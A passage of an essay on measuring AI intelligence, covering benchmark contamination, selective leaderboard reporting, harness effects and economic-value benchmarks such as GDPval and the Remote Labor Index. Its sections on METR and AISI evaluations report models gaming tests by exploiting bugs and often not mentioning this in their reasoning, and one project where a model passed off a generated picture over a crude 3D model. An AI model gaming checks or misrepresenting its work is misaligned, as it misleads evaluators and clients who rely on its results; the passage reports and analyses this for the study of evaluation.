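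About 38 per cent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used human exams or other existing sources. One of their examples is AIME, an American maths competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are manageable by hand, so a model could do well on it and still fail at the same kind of problem with larger numbers. Human exams also rarely repeat a question in different words, because a student who understands it the first time will normally understand it the second. Language models have been less dependable, and Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted their scores considerably.

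Benchmarks can also underestimate a model's ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a specific format, and following the format can itself be difficult for a model. A model that gives the right answer in the wrong place may get no marks, whereas a human examiner would probably understand the answer.

Researchers could test whether bar exam scores predict good legal work by models. They would need an independent assessment of the work and many models, with enough variety among them to calculate a correlation. But Kearns points out that models are an awkward population to study. Companies may release only those that did well in internal tests, and the population changes much faster than the human one, so a correlation among last year's models might not hold for next year's.

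### Intelligence as a thick concept

Suppose a grandmother can settle almost any quarrel and her grandson can rotate complicated shapes in his head. The grandson will score higher on a test made up of shapes, but settling quarrels could still be a form of intelligence.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that the difficulty comes from the word "intelligence". Philosophers call a concept **thick** if it describes and evaluates at once. For example, calling someone open-minded describes how they respond to evidence and also praises them for it. "Intelligent" works the same way, so whoever decides which abilities belong in an intelligence test also decides which abilities deserve praise. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Cave, among others, who have argued that any attempt to define or measure such a concept builds values into it.

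Someone has to choose the tests before anyone can calculate g, so g can't settle what counts as intelligence, though some psychologists have hoped it would. Checking a test against later success also involves a choice. The psychologist Arthur Jensen thought a valid IQ test should improve predictions of performance in a "larger, more important sphere of activity", but statistics can't determine which activities are important. For much of the twentieth century, British schools used intelligence tests to sort children into more and less academic streams, so the choice of questions affected which education a child received.

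Values influence what people study in every science. People study heart disease, for example, to prevent deaths from it. In intelligence testing, the designer's values also help to determine what counts as intelligence, including whether settling quarrels counts. Wanting a warm house, by comparison, explains why someone buys a thermometer but has no effect on what temperature is. The test scores still aren't arbitrary, because once the designer has chosen the shapes, how many of them a person can rotate is a matter of fact.

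### Whether a yardstick can be neutral

Perhaps a scale for AI could be useful in the way shoe sizes are, without implying that higher is better. "Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues, proposes a scale for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues modelled the scale on the levels of automation in self-driving cars and wanted it to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. They were willing to revise their definition later. People can agree to use such a scale without claiming that it captures what intelligence really is, much as they can use g as shorthand without believing that it causes anything.

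Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the proposal soon stops being neutral. Morris and colleagues want the tasks to reflect things that people value besides economic output, even when those things are harder to measure. They also leave out physical tasks without explaining why, although such tasks are not necessarily harder to score. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, suggested testing whether a machine could go into an ordinary American home and make a cup of coffee. A robot that could do this and run the rest of the household would get no credit for it on a scale that counts only mental tasks.

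This is a good objection to "Levels of AGI", but it doesn't show that every shared scale must fail. A research group could publish a list of forty tasks, report how many each system completes and call the result "the forty-task score". People who disagreed about what matters could all use it, as long as they remembered what was on the list. If the group renamed it "the intelligence score", a hospital choosing between two systems might reasonably assume the system with the higher score was the better assistant. Whether the hospital was right would depend on how well the forty tasks matched the work on its wards.

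## What happens to benchmark scores once developers aim at them

If hospitals start buying assistants based on the forty-task score, every developer will want a higher one. The honest way to raise it is to build a better assistant, but there are easier ways. The forty tasks may end up in the assistant's training text. A developer may test ten versions and publish only the best result, or train the assistant to answer in the style the markers like. The assistant may also find a way to pass a task without doing it. The score would still be worth something, since the assistant may have improved too, but the hospitals couldn't tell how much of the rise came from improvement.

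### A coding test with public answers

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a language model can repair software. Each task is based on a problem that programmers reported and later fixed in one of twelve public projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. Automated tests that the model can't see then check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, kept 500 that seemed sound, and called the set SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon quoted their scores on it when they announced models.

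By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had failed to solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent). One set of tests accepted a repair only if it contained a function with a particular name, which the model had not been told to use. Another set checked for repairs to three separate issues when the task description mentioned only one.

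These faults lower scores. If all 82 problems were impossible for a model working only from the report, and the other 418 were sound, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent. A model at 80.9 would have almost nothing left to gain. (The 59.4 per cent applies only to the hard problems in the audit, not to the whole benchmark.)

OpenAI also found **contamination**, which means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. The reports and repairs were on public websites from which developers collect training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each could reproduce the original repair or the problem's exact wording for some tasks.

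Contamination raises scores more when the tests are faulty. If a test requires a function name that the problem description doesn't give, a good repair will fail unless it uses that name, which a programmer who has seen the original repair will know. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included a setting that the tests required but that was missing from the problem description. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen, and stopped reporting the score.

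The score depended on what counted as a correct repair. The tests accepted only repairs that matched the original in certain details, while the engineers accepted any repair that worked.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a review by engineers found 249. The engineers complained more often that the tests checked too little, so that a half-finished repair could pass. That fault raises scores, so it is unclear whether the broken tasks make scores too high or too low overall.

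Contamination is hard to rule out on any public test. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite an experiment in which some commercial models could guess a wrong answer that researchers had hidden from a multiple-choice question. Wrong answers are fairly arbitrary, so a model that can supply the missing one has probably seen the question. They also cite a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no method of detecting contamination works reliably in all circumstances.

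### Publishing the best of many results

In Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, a visitor types any question, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply, so there are no set answers to memorise. A model's score depends on how often it wins and how strong its opponents are.

Developers can still aim at the voters' tastes. In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared on the leaderboard. The Arena team said that Meta had customised this version to appeal to human voters and should have made that clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The team then added the version that anyone could download. Tests marked by language models have a similar weakness. Landgrebe and Smith cite studies in which these markers favoured longer answers, and in which citations and formatting swayed them whether or not the answer was right.

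In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million Arena contests and found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model in private and release only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

If the 27 versions were equally good and each score contained a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would overstate its version's quality by about 20 points on average. A company that tested only one version would get no such advantage. Real versions also differ in quality, so the highest score reflects voters' preferences as well as luck. The Arena team defended the practice partly for this reason, calling private testing a legitimate way to find the most suitable version, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The team also said it published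 only the score of the version the company released, a reply that disappointed Willison.

Companies also received unequal amounts of data from the contests. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth, while 83 models that anyone could download got less than a third between them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. ArenaHard uses the same kind of questions as the Arena, so the experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data raises scores on similar tests, but weak evidence that it improves a model at anything else.

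Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that voters saw one of those models less often than its rivals. They disclose this. The Arena team has since adopted some of their suggestions. LMArena promised in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* to state openly that every developer may test several versions, and Arena's policy as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, does so. Singh and colleagues had also found that 205 of 243 models had disappeared without an announcement, and the policy now provides a public list of retired models.

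Under the same policy, a score that includes votes from before a model's release remains preliminary until enough new votes come in. This largely removes the effect of luck, because a version that was lucky in the first round of voting is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. The developer still benefits from having chosen the version that voters like most out of 27. Singh and colleagues wanted every result published and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. Arena still sends the results of unreleased versions only to the developer, and its policy doesn't limit the number of versions.

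### Passing a task without doing it

Developers often train models by rewarding them for passing automated tests, and a model that passes by exploiting a loophole gets the same reward as one that does the task. Some models now look for loopholes in tests run by people other than their developers.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's **time horizon**, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids.

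Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. If the tester discards the four tasks with cheating, the rate is three out of six, or 50 per cent.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but also removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication,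 though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

Counting a cheated task as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved it honestly, but a pupil who copies an answer might have been able to work it out. Counting it as a success assumes that finding loopholes is part of the ability being tested. A company that wants working software gains nothing from a program that only fools the tests, but someone who worries about what the model could do to a bank's computers might reasonably want to count skill at finding loopholes. Better detection of cheating wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the two want to measure different things.

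*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports similar behaviour in every model it checked. Each model sometimes tried to cheat in exercises that involve hacking into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1 per cent. AISI used a language model to detect the attempts, and because that model may have missed some, AISI treats the rates as minimums. The rates showed no clear trend as models became more capable, and AISI thinks training methods explain much of the difference between models.

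These rates depend on what each task permits. The exercises involve hacking, so an attack on one machine may be the right answer while the same attack on another is cheating. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, and AISI doesn't assume that they meant to deceive anyone.

The rates also include failed attempts, so they don't measure how much cheating inflated any score. AISI's staff check the records of its published evaluations by hand, and as far as they know, no model has cheated successfully in those results. Asking the models would have been less reliable, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

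### One model, two scores

A model's score can also change a lot with the test set-up, even if nobody cheats. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from Chollet's organisation ARC Prize, puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions. The model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher if it uses fewer actions.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A **harness** is the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard one, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the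 setting for no extended reasoning.

OpenAI had complained about the harness before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and eventually its earlier actions too. A person who forgot her plan after each move and had only brief notes to remind her would play badly. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support the paper's main point.

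Which score to use depends on whether memory counts as part of the model or as extra equipment. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness so that it tests every company's model the same way, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. The other score is more useful to a business that would use Astra with its memory switched on.

People can sensibly use either score, as long as they compare models on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including its own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. The 7.8 came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

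### Why benchmarks worked anyway

Critics have complained about benchmarks for decades, and AI has advanced enormously while researchers competed on them. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." According to statistical theory, researchers should keep test questions locked away. Instead, they put the questions online and tried thousands of models on them. Hardt accepts the critics' objections but thinks they don't explain why benchmarks have worked.

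ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is his main example. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says that a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet in 2012 and started the boom in deep learning. ImageNet then supported real improvements for nearly a decade. According to the same article, the most advanced AI methods could not beat simple statistical ones on a speech-recognition benchmark in 1987, and this poor result helped bring on a long slump in AI research.

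Hardt's explanation is that rankings hold up better than scores. Suppose two image classifiers get 90 and 85 per cent on an old test, and 78 and 72 per cent on a new one. Both scores fell, but the better classifier on the first test was also better on the second. Researchers found this pattern repeatedly. They also built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but was as different as possible in other ways. When they trained the main ImageNet designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A researcher choosing which design to develop further could therefore trust ImageNet's rankings, even if its percentages were misleading.

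A ranking survives a fault that affects every competitor about equally, but faults often affect language models unequally. The models train on huge amounts of internet text, and some have seen more of a test than others. Hardt compares them to students who have prepared unequally for an exam, and suggests training every model on the same practice material before testing it. Private testing on the Arena also affected the ranking, since only some companies did much of it. GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking depended on how testers treated cheating. The 11.3-hour estimate puts it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, but the 270-hour figure would put it far above both.

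Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another difficulty, because adding a weaker model can change the order of the models above it. Suppose models are ranked by their average place across five tasks, and model A beats model B on three and loses to it on two. A's average place is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A ranks first. Then a weaker model, C, is added. It comes last on the three tasks that A wins but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average place falls to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now ranks first. Hardt reports that weak models can reorder the leaders on popular benchmarks too, and that rankings are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes when the tasks are more varied.

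### How much of a rise is real

On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The 249 tasks that the engineers called broken can't explain all of that rise. At 80.3 per cent, a model passes 587 of the 731 tasks. Suppose it passed all 249 broken ones. It must still have passed 338 of the other 482, or 70 per cent. The earlier model, at 23.3 per cent, passed only 170 tasks in total, so it can't have passed more than 35 per cent of those 482. Even then, the pass rate on them almost doubled.

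Some of that increase may come from contamination, although OpenAI found much less of it in SWE-bench Pro than in the older benchmark. Developers may also have trained their models on many similar repairs. That training would make a model more useful for fixing bugs, but not necessarily for designing new programs.

Landgrebe and Smith see a warning in the first results on SWE-bench Pro. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it, when comparable models scored over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. The gap suggested that the older scores were inflated, although the new tasks were also harder. Scores on SWE-bench Pro later rose to 80.3 per cent, which weakens this argument. If the older scores had come mostly from memorised answers, scores on the new tasks would have stayed low for longer, unless the answers to those leaked just as quickly.

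Solving an unsolved problem is a different kind of evidence from a benchmark score, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Mathematicians can check its proof. But a developer chooses which successes to announce, so a single proof is weak evidence of how the model would do on a typical problem.

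### Moving the goalposts

When a machine passes a test of intelligence, people often decide it was the wrong test. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer complains that people change the standard whenever AI improves. He thinks most people from 1995 would call today's systems humanlike, or perhaps superhuman.

Neth replies that moving the goalposts is often reasonable. If a machine passes a benchmark meant as a proxy for intelligence without being generally intelligent, the proxy is faulty and people should replace it. He takes this view of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. *Transcendence* (2023) describes the Turing test as a case of Goodhart's law, though it still treats a pass as evidence of one kind of intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that it makes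 no sense in science to settle permanently on a single benchmark, because researchers need more sensitive instruments as they learn more.

Neth's argument requires some way of knowing that the machine lacks general intelligence, other than its being a machine. This was easy to tell with Deep Blue, which could only play chess. It is harder with a model that writes software, proves theorems and learns unfamiliar games. A sceptic who rejects a test should be able to name something that an intelligent person can do and the model can't.

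Suppose a father tells his daughter that she can walk to school alone once she knows the rules of the road. She recites them perfectly, but he realises that reciting rules is different from crossing a street, so he asks her to cross one while he watches. This better tests what he cared about all along. But if she crosses safely and he keeps adding tests, she may reasonably suspect that he never meant to let her walk alone.

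Landgrebe and Smith's position invites the same suspicion. They argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, because human intelligence arises from a system too complex for anyone to model adequately. They reject the evidence from benchmarks on the grounds of contamination and flawed tests. Their scepticism would be unfalsifiable if they treated every low score as proof of inability and every high score as a sign of contamination, but they accept that some high scores may be clean. Critics can also attack their mathematical premises directly. Still, on their view a high score is unlikely to change anyone's mind, so it matters what other evidence they would accept.

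Believers can protect their view in the same way by blaming every low score on the harness. OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 was stronger than such an excuse because anyone could test it by changing the settings. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects both habits. It argues that odd mistakes alone don't show that a model lacks general intelligence, and that excellent results on one type of task don't show that it has broad abilities.

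It helps to say beforehand what a result would mean. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard when it declined to call Astra AGI. It had also expected AI to keep needing more actions than people. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels, and ARC Prize acknowledged that it had been wrong.

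Some disputes about whether the standard for intelligence has shifted are really disagreements about what intelligence is. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* discusses a claim that current language models are generally intelligent, even though they don't form independent goals. Its defenders say that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. A critic replies that they dismiss the requirement too quickly. A better test could show how much autonomy a model has, but not whether intelligence requires it.

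## Economic output as a measure of intelligence

Several definitions of general AI judge a system by the jobs it can do or the money it can make. Employers take a similar approach when they hire. They rarely define intelligence first, and instead ask whether the person can do the work and what it would be worth to them. These definitions are meant to provide a test that can be settled by measurement, which debates about autonomy and understanding have not produced.

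### Jobs, wages and a pot of money

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare three definitions based on economic output. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested in a 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar that a capable system should be able to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

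These tests can produce different results for the same machine. Suppose an economy has 100 jobs, of which 90 pay $20,000 a year and ten pay $300,000. A system that can do only the 90 lower-paid jobs scores 90 per cent on Nilsson's test, but those jobs earn only 37.5 per cent of all wages. Even if it does them better than people, whether it meets OpenAI's definition depends on whether "most" refers to jobs or to dollars.

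There is a good case for measuring intelligence by economic output. A client who pays $600 for an animation has a reason to check it closely, while a visitor to Chatbot Arena loses nothing by voting carelessly. The tasks exist because someone needed them done, not because they were easy to mark. Most jobs also require several skills. A letting agent has to read a lease, notice what is missing from it and write to an angry tenant, none of which a chess program like Deep Blue could do.

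Prices also seem to supply the weights that Legg and Hutter's formula could not. An audit and a logo have little in common, but each has a price, and one can add the prices.

Money can still come from luck or from other people's losses. A system that bets its whole $100,000 on a fair gamble with a one-in-ten chance of winning will pass Suleyman's test one time in ten, and a developer who runs fifty copies will almost certainly see at least one pass. Repeating the test would show that such a system had passed by luck, but a system that makes $900,000 by defrauding pensioners might pass every time without producing anything of value.

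Income also depends on whether people are willing and allowed to buy. A machine that diagnoses illness very well earns nothing as a doctor where the law forbids it to practise. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) point out in *GDPval* that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so growth figures reflect what a technology can do only after a long delay. They therefore gave AI models sample tasks from professional work and had experts judge the results.

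### How two tests choose and grade work

GDPval is a benchmark from OpenAI. In Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), Tejal Patwardhan describes it as a key way for the company to measure progress towards AGI.

The researchers began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the largest total wages among those that people do mostly on computers. This gave them 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment, and another is to write up an insurance investigation. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

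An expert grades a model by comparing two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a professional in the expert's own occupation. Each comparison takes over an hour, and two experts agree about 71 per cent of the time. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

GDP and wages determine which occupations enter the test but don't otherwise affect the score. The 220 tasks that OpenAI has published include five from each occupation, so concierges count as much as film producers. The researchers estimated each task's value by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median wage. These values range from about $13 to $4,114, but all tasks count equally.

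*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses work that clients had already paid for. The researchers, mostly from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought samples of finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each of the 240 projects includes a brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished version. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less.

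Three evaluators compare the AI system's work with the professional's. They judge whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The majority decides whether the project passes, and the system's **automation rate** is the share of projects that pass.

This rate also counts every project once, whatever its price, but Mazeika and colleagues separately report how much money each system would have earned. Manus, the best system at launch, passed 2.5 per cent of the projects but would have earned only 1.2 per cent of the money. Grok 4 passed five projects and GPT-5 passed four, but Grok 4 would have earned less ($858 against $1,180). A difference of one project is weak evidence about which system is better, but the two rankings show that even in a test built from real prices, someone has to choose between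 counting projects and counting dollars.

Neither test covers physical work or work that depends on talking to people. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring and project management, for example, and covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. GDPval's instructions include everything a model needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Many employees spend a good part of their week finding out what their manager wants, so GDPval leaves out an important part of office work.

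People who agree to measure economic value may still choose different work to test. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that choosing tasks by share of GDP is a mistake, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields. Their benchmark covers chip design, biology and quantitative trading, among others, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores only 12 per cent on it, partly because the chosen tasks are harder. GDPval covers both government and real estate, so a ministry that wanted to know how AI might affect its staff would learn more from GDPval.

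### Why the two scores are so far apart

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared the two tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* The best score on GDPval was 74 per cent, by GPT-5.2 Pro, up from 47.6 per cent when the benchmark came out. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4 per cent. Taken alone, the first score might suggest that AI had overtaken professionals, and the second that it could do almost no paid work.

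Much of the gap probably comes from the kinds of work involved. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, mostly delivered as text, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index includes projects such as modelling a set of earbuds in 3D or arranging "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments, and models have been much weaker at work with images and sound. What the Remote Labor Index counts as remote labor also depends partly on what is convenient to grade. Its evaluators view everything in a web browser, so the designers left out work that is hard to judge there, including much of the programming that keeps websites running.

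Brand and Burnham also thought the projects were harder because they take people longer. Later results make this less likely. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reports that models were no less likely to succeed on projects that take people longer. For example, the models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they could finish some programming in minutes that would take a person hours.

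The software around the models also affected their scores. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, each model had an hour per project and few of the relevant programs. By July 2026, each had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. The highest automation rate rose to 15.8 per cent, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 per cent. Because the models and the software improved together, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 per cent after the testers had already greatly improved the software, which suggests that better models account for much of the later rise.

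Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no margin of error. With 240 projects, a score of 15.8 per cent has a margin of four to five points either way from chance alone. This doesn't cast doubt on the rise from 2.5 per cent, but it makes small differences between models meaningless.

The two tests also set different standards. An expert can prefer one GDPval report to another without thinking either is good enough to buy, whereas a project in the Remote Labor Index passes only if a client would accept it. GDPval can still be the stricter test, because acceptable work can lose to better work. When other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost its comparison, their most common verdict was that it was acceptable but not as good as the human's.

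A client's willingness to pay for work indicates its quality only if she can tell good work from bad. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model and a realistic picture of that model. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might well have paid. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 per cent. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, much as Hardt found with rankings on older benchmarks.

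More recent evidence is thinner. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 6.2 percentage points on GDPval v2, an internal OpenAI test with longer assignments. Without a starting score, that gain shows improvement but not whether anyone would accept the work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. One employer is a small sample, though Epoch AI knew exactly what it wanted done.

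### From activity to value

A fast worker isn't necessarily a useful one. GPT-5 produced its GDPval work about 90 times as fast as the professionals, who took 404 minutes on average. But someone has to check the result, which took an expert 109 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues supposed that a professional tries GPT-5 once, checks its work and does the task herself unless GPT-5's version is better than a human's, as it was 39 per cent of the time. GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes, so her average time is:

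4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

She works about 1.12 times as fast as before, not 90 times. With GPT-4o, an older model that won only 12.5 per cent of its comparisons, checking took more time than the model saved.

This estimate understates the model's value if she can repair a poor draft instead of starting again, but overstates it if she misses a serious mistake, because it leaves out what such mistakes cost. On the same assumptions, GPT-5 saves about $54 per task. If using it led to one extra $10,000 mistake in every hundred tasks, those mistakes would cost an average of $100 per task, which is more than the saving.

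A programmer's activity is writing code, her output is the software she releases, and the value of that software is what it does for its users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. A team that saw both increases would do 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much coding per release. A manager who measured only activity would think the team's productivity had nearly tripled.

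There are several possible explanations. Testing code and deciding what to build may now be what holds programmers up, if these still take as long as before. People also have limited time for new software, so extra releases may compete for the same users. Or the benefits may take longer to appear.

Downloads are also a proxy. A scheduling program that twenty hospitals download could do more good than a game with a million players, and a release that fixes an existing program may help people without attracting new users. So the study doesn't show that the extra code was worthless, but it is good evidence against measuring the value of code by its amount. Neth gives an example of the same mistake outside software, in which a university department maximises its publication count and ends up flooding journals with variations of the same paper.

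### What a price leaves out

Sales are better evidence of value than downloads, because buyers have to give something up. But much useful work is unpaid. Suppose a man and his neighbour each look after their own elderly mother. If each looked after the other's mother instead, for $30,000 a year, GDP would rise by $60,000 a year even though the amount of care stayed the same. A free AI system that helped them both give better care at home might add nothing to GDP.

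A price also leaves out harm to anyone who isn't part of the sale. If a company pays for an AI system that makes a million sales calls at dinner time, the fee reflects what the calls are worth to the company but not the disturbance to the people who answer them. The system could score well on sales and still leave people worse off overall.

A buyer usually gains more than she pays. She might pay $5 for an antibiotic when she would have paid $5,000 if she had to. Free goods are the extreme case, since an online encyclopedia can be useful to millions of people who pay nothing for it.

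This creates a problem for a definition based on economically valuable work. If AI reduces the price of a $600 animation to $50, and clients don't order many more, total spending on animation falls, even though clients are better off. Animation may then look less economically valuable because machines have become better at it. Mazeika and colleagues avoid this by keeping the original prices and calculating how much cheaper AI makes the same set of projects, which they call "autoflation". Over time, though, clients want different projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, reports that demand for freelance work is already shifting and that clients are asking for new combinations of skills.

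### A thousand dollars for one person or fifty for ten

Suppose that system A gives a woman with an income of $1,000,000 something she would pay at most $1,000 for. System B gives ten people, each with an income of $1,000, something they would each pay at most $50 for. Measured by what people would pay, A has produced $1,000 of value and B has produced $500.

But what people would pay depends on what they have. For each of the ten, $50 is 5 per cent of a year's income, while $1,000 is a tenth of one per cent of hers. One common way to allow for this is to measure welfare by the logarithm of income, which means that every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. If we treat each benefit as an addition to income, then:

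gain from A = ln(1,001,000 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0010

gain from B = 10 × ln(1,050 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.488

On this measure, B did about 490 times as much good. The logarithm is itself a value judgement, and other formulas give very different answers:

| Measure of a person's welfare | Which system does more good | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A | 2 times |
| Square root of income | B | about 16 times |
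| Logarithm of income | B | about 490 times |
| Minus 1 ÷ income | B | about 477,000 times |

When researchers ask people at different incomes how satisfied they are with their lives, reported satisfaction often rises roughly in line with the logarithm of income. Such findings can help with weighing gains to different people, but someone still has to decide whether satisfaction is what matters and whether a gain to one person can make up for a loss to another. Adding up dollars doesn't avoid these decisions, because it treats a dollar as equally important whoever receives it.

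Many economists would defend the dollar total differently. System A creates more value, so there is more to share. If the government took $700 from the rich woman and gave $70 to each of the ten, she would still be $300 better off and they would each have more than B would have given them, so everyone would do better with A. This is a strong argument for A if the government will actually make the transfer at little cost. If it won't, the ten people get nothing from A, even though someone could have compensated them.

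### The same argument over GDP

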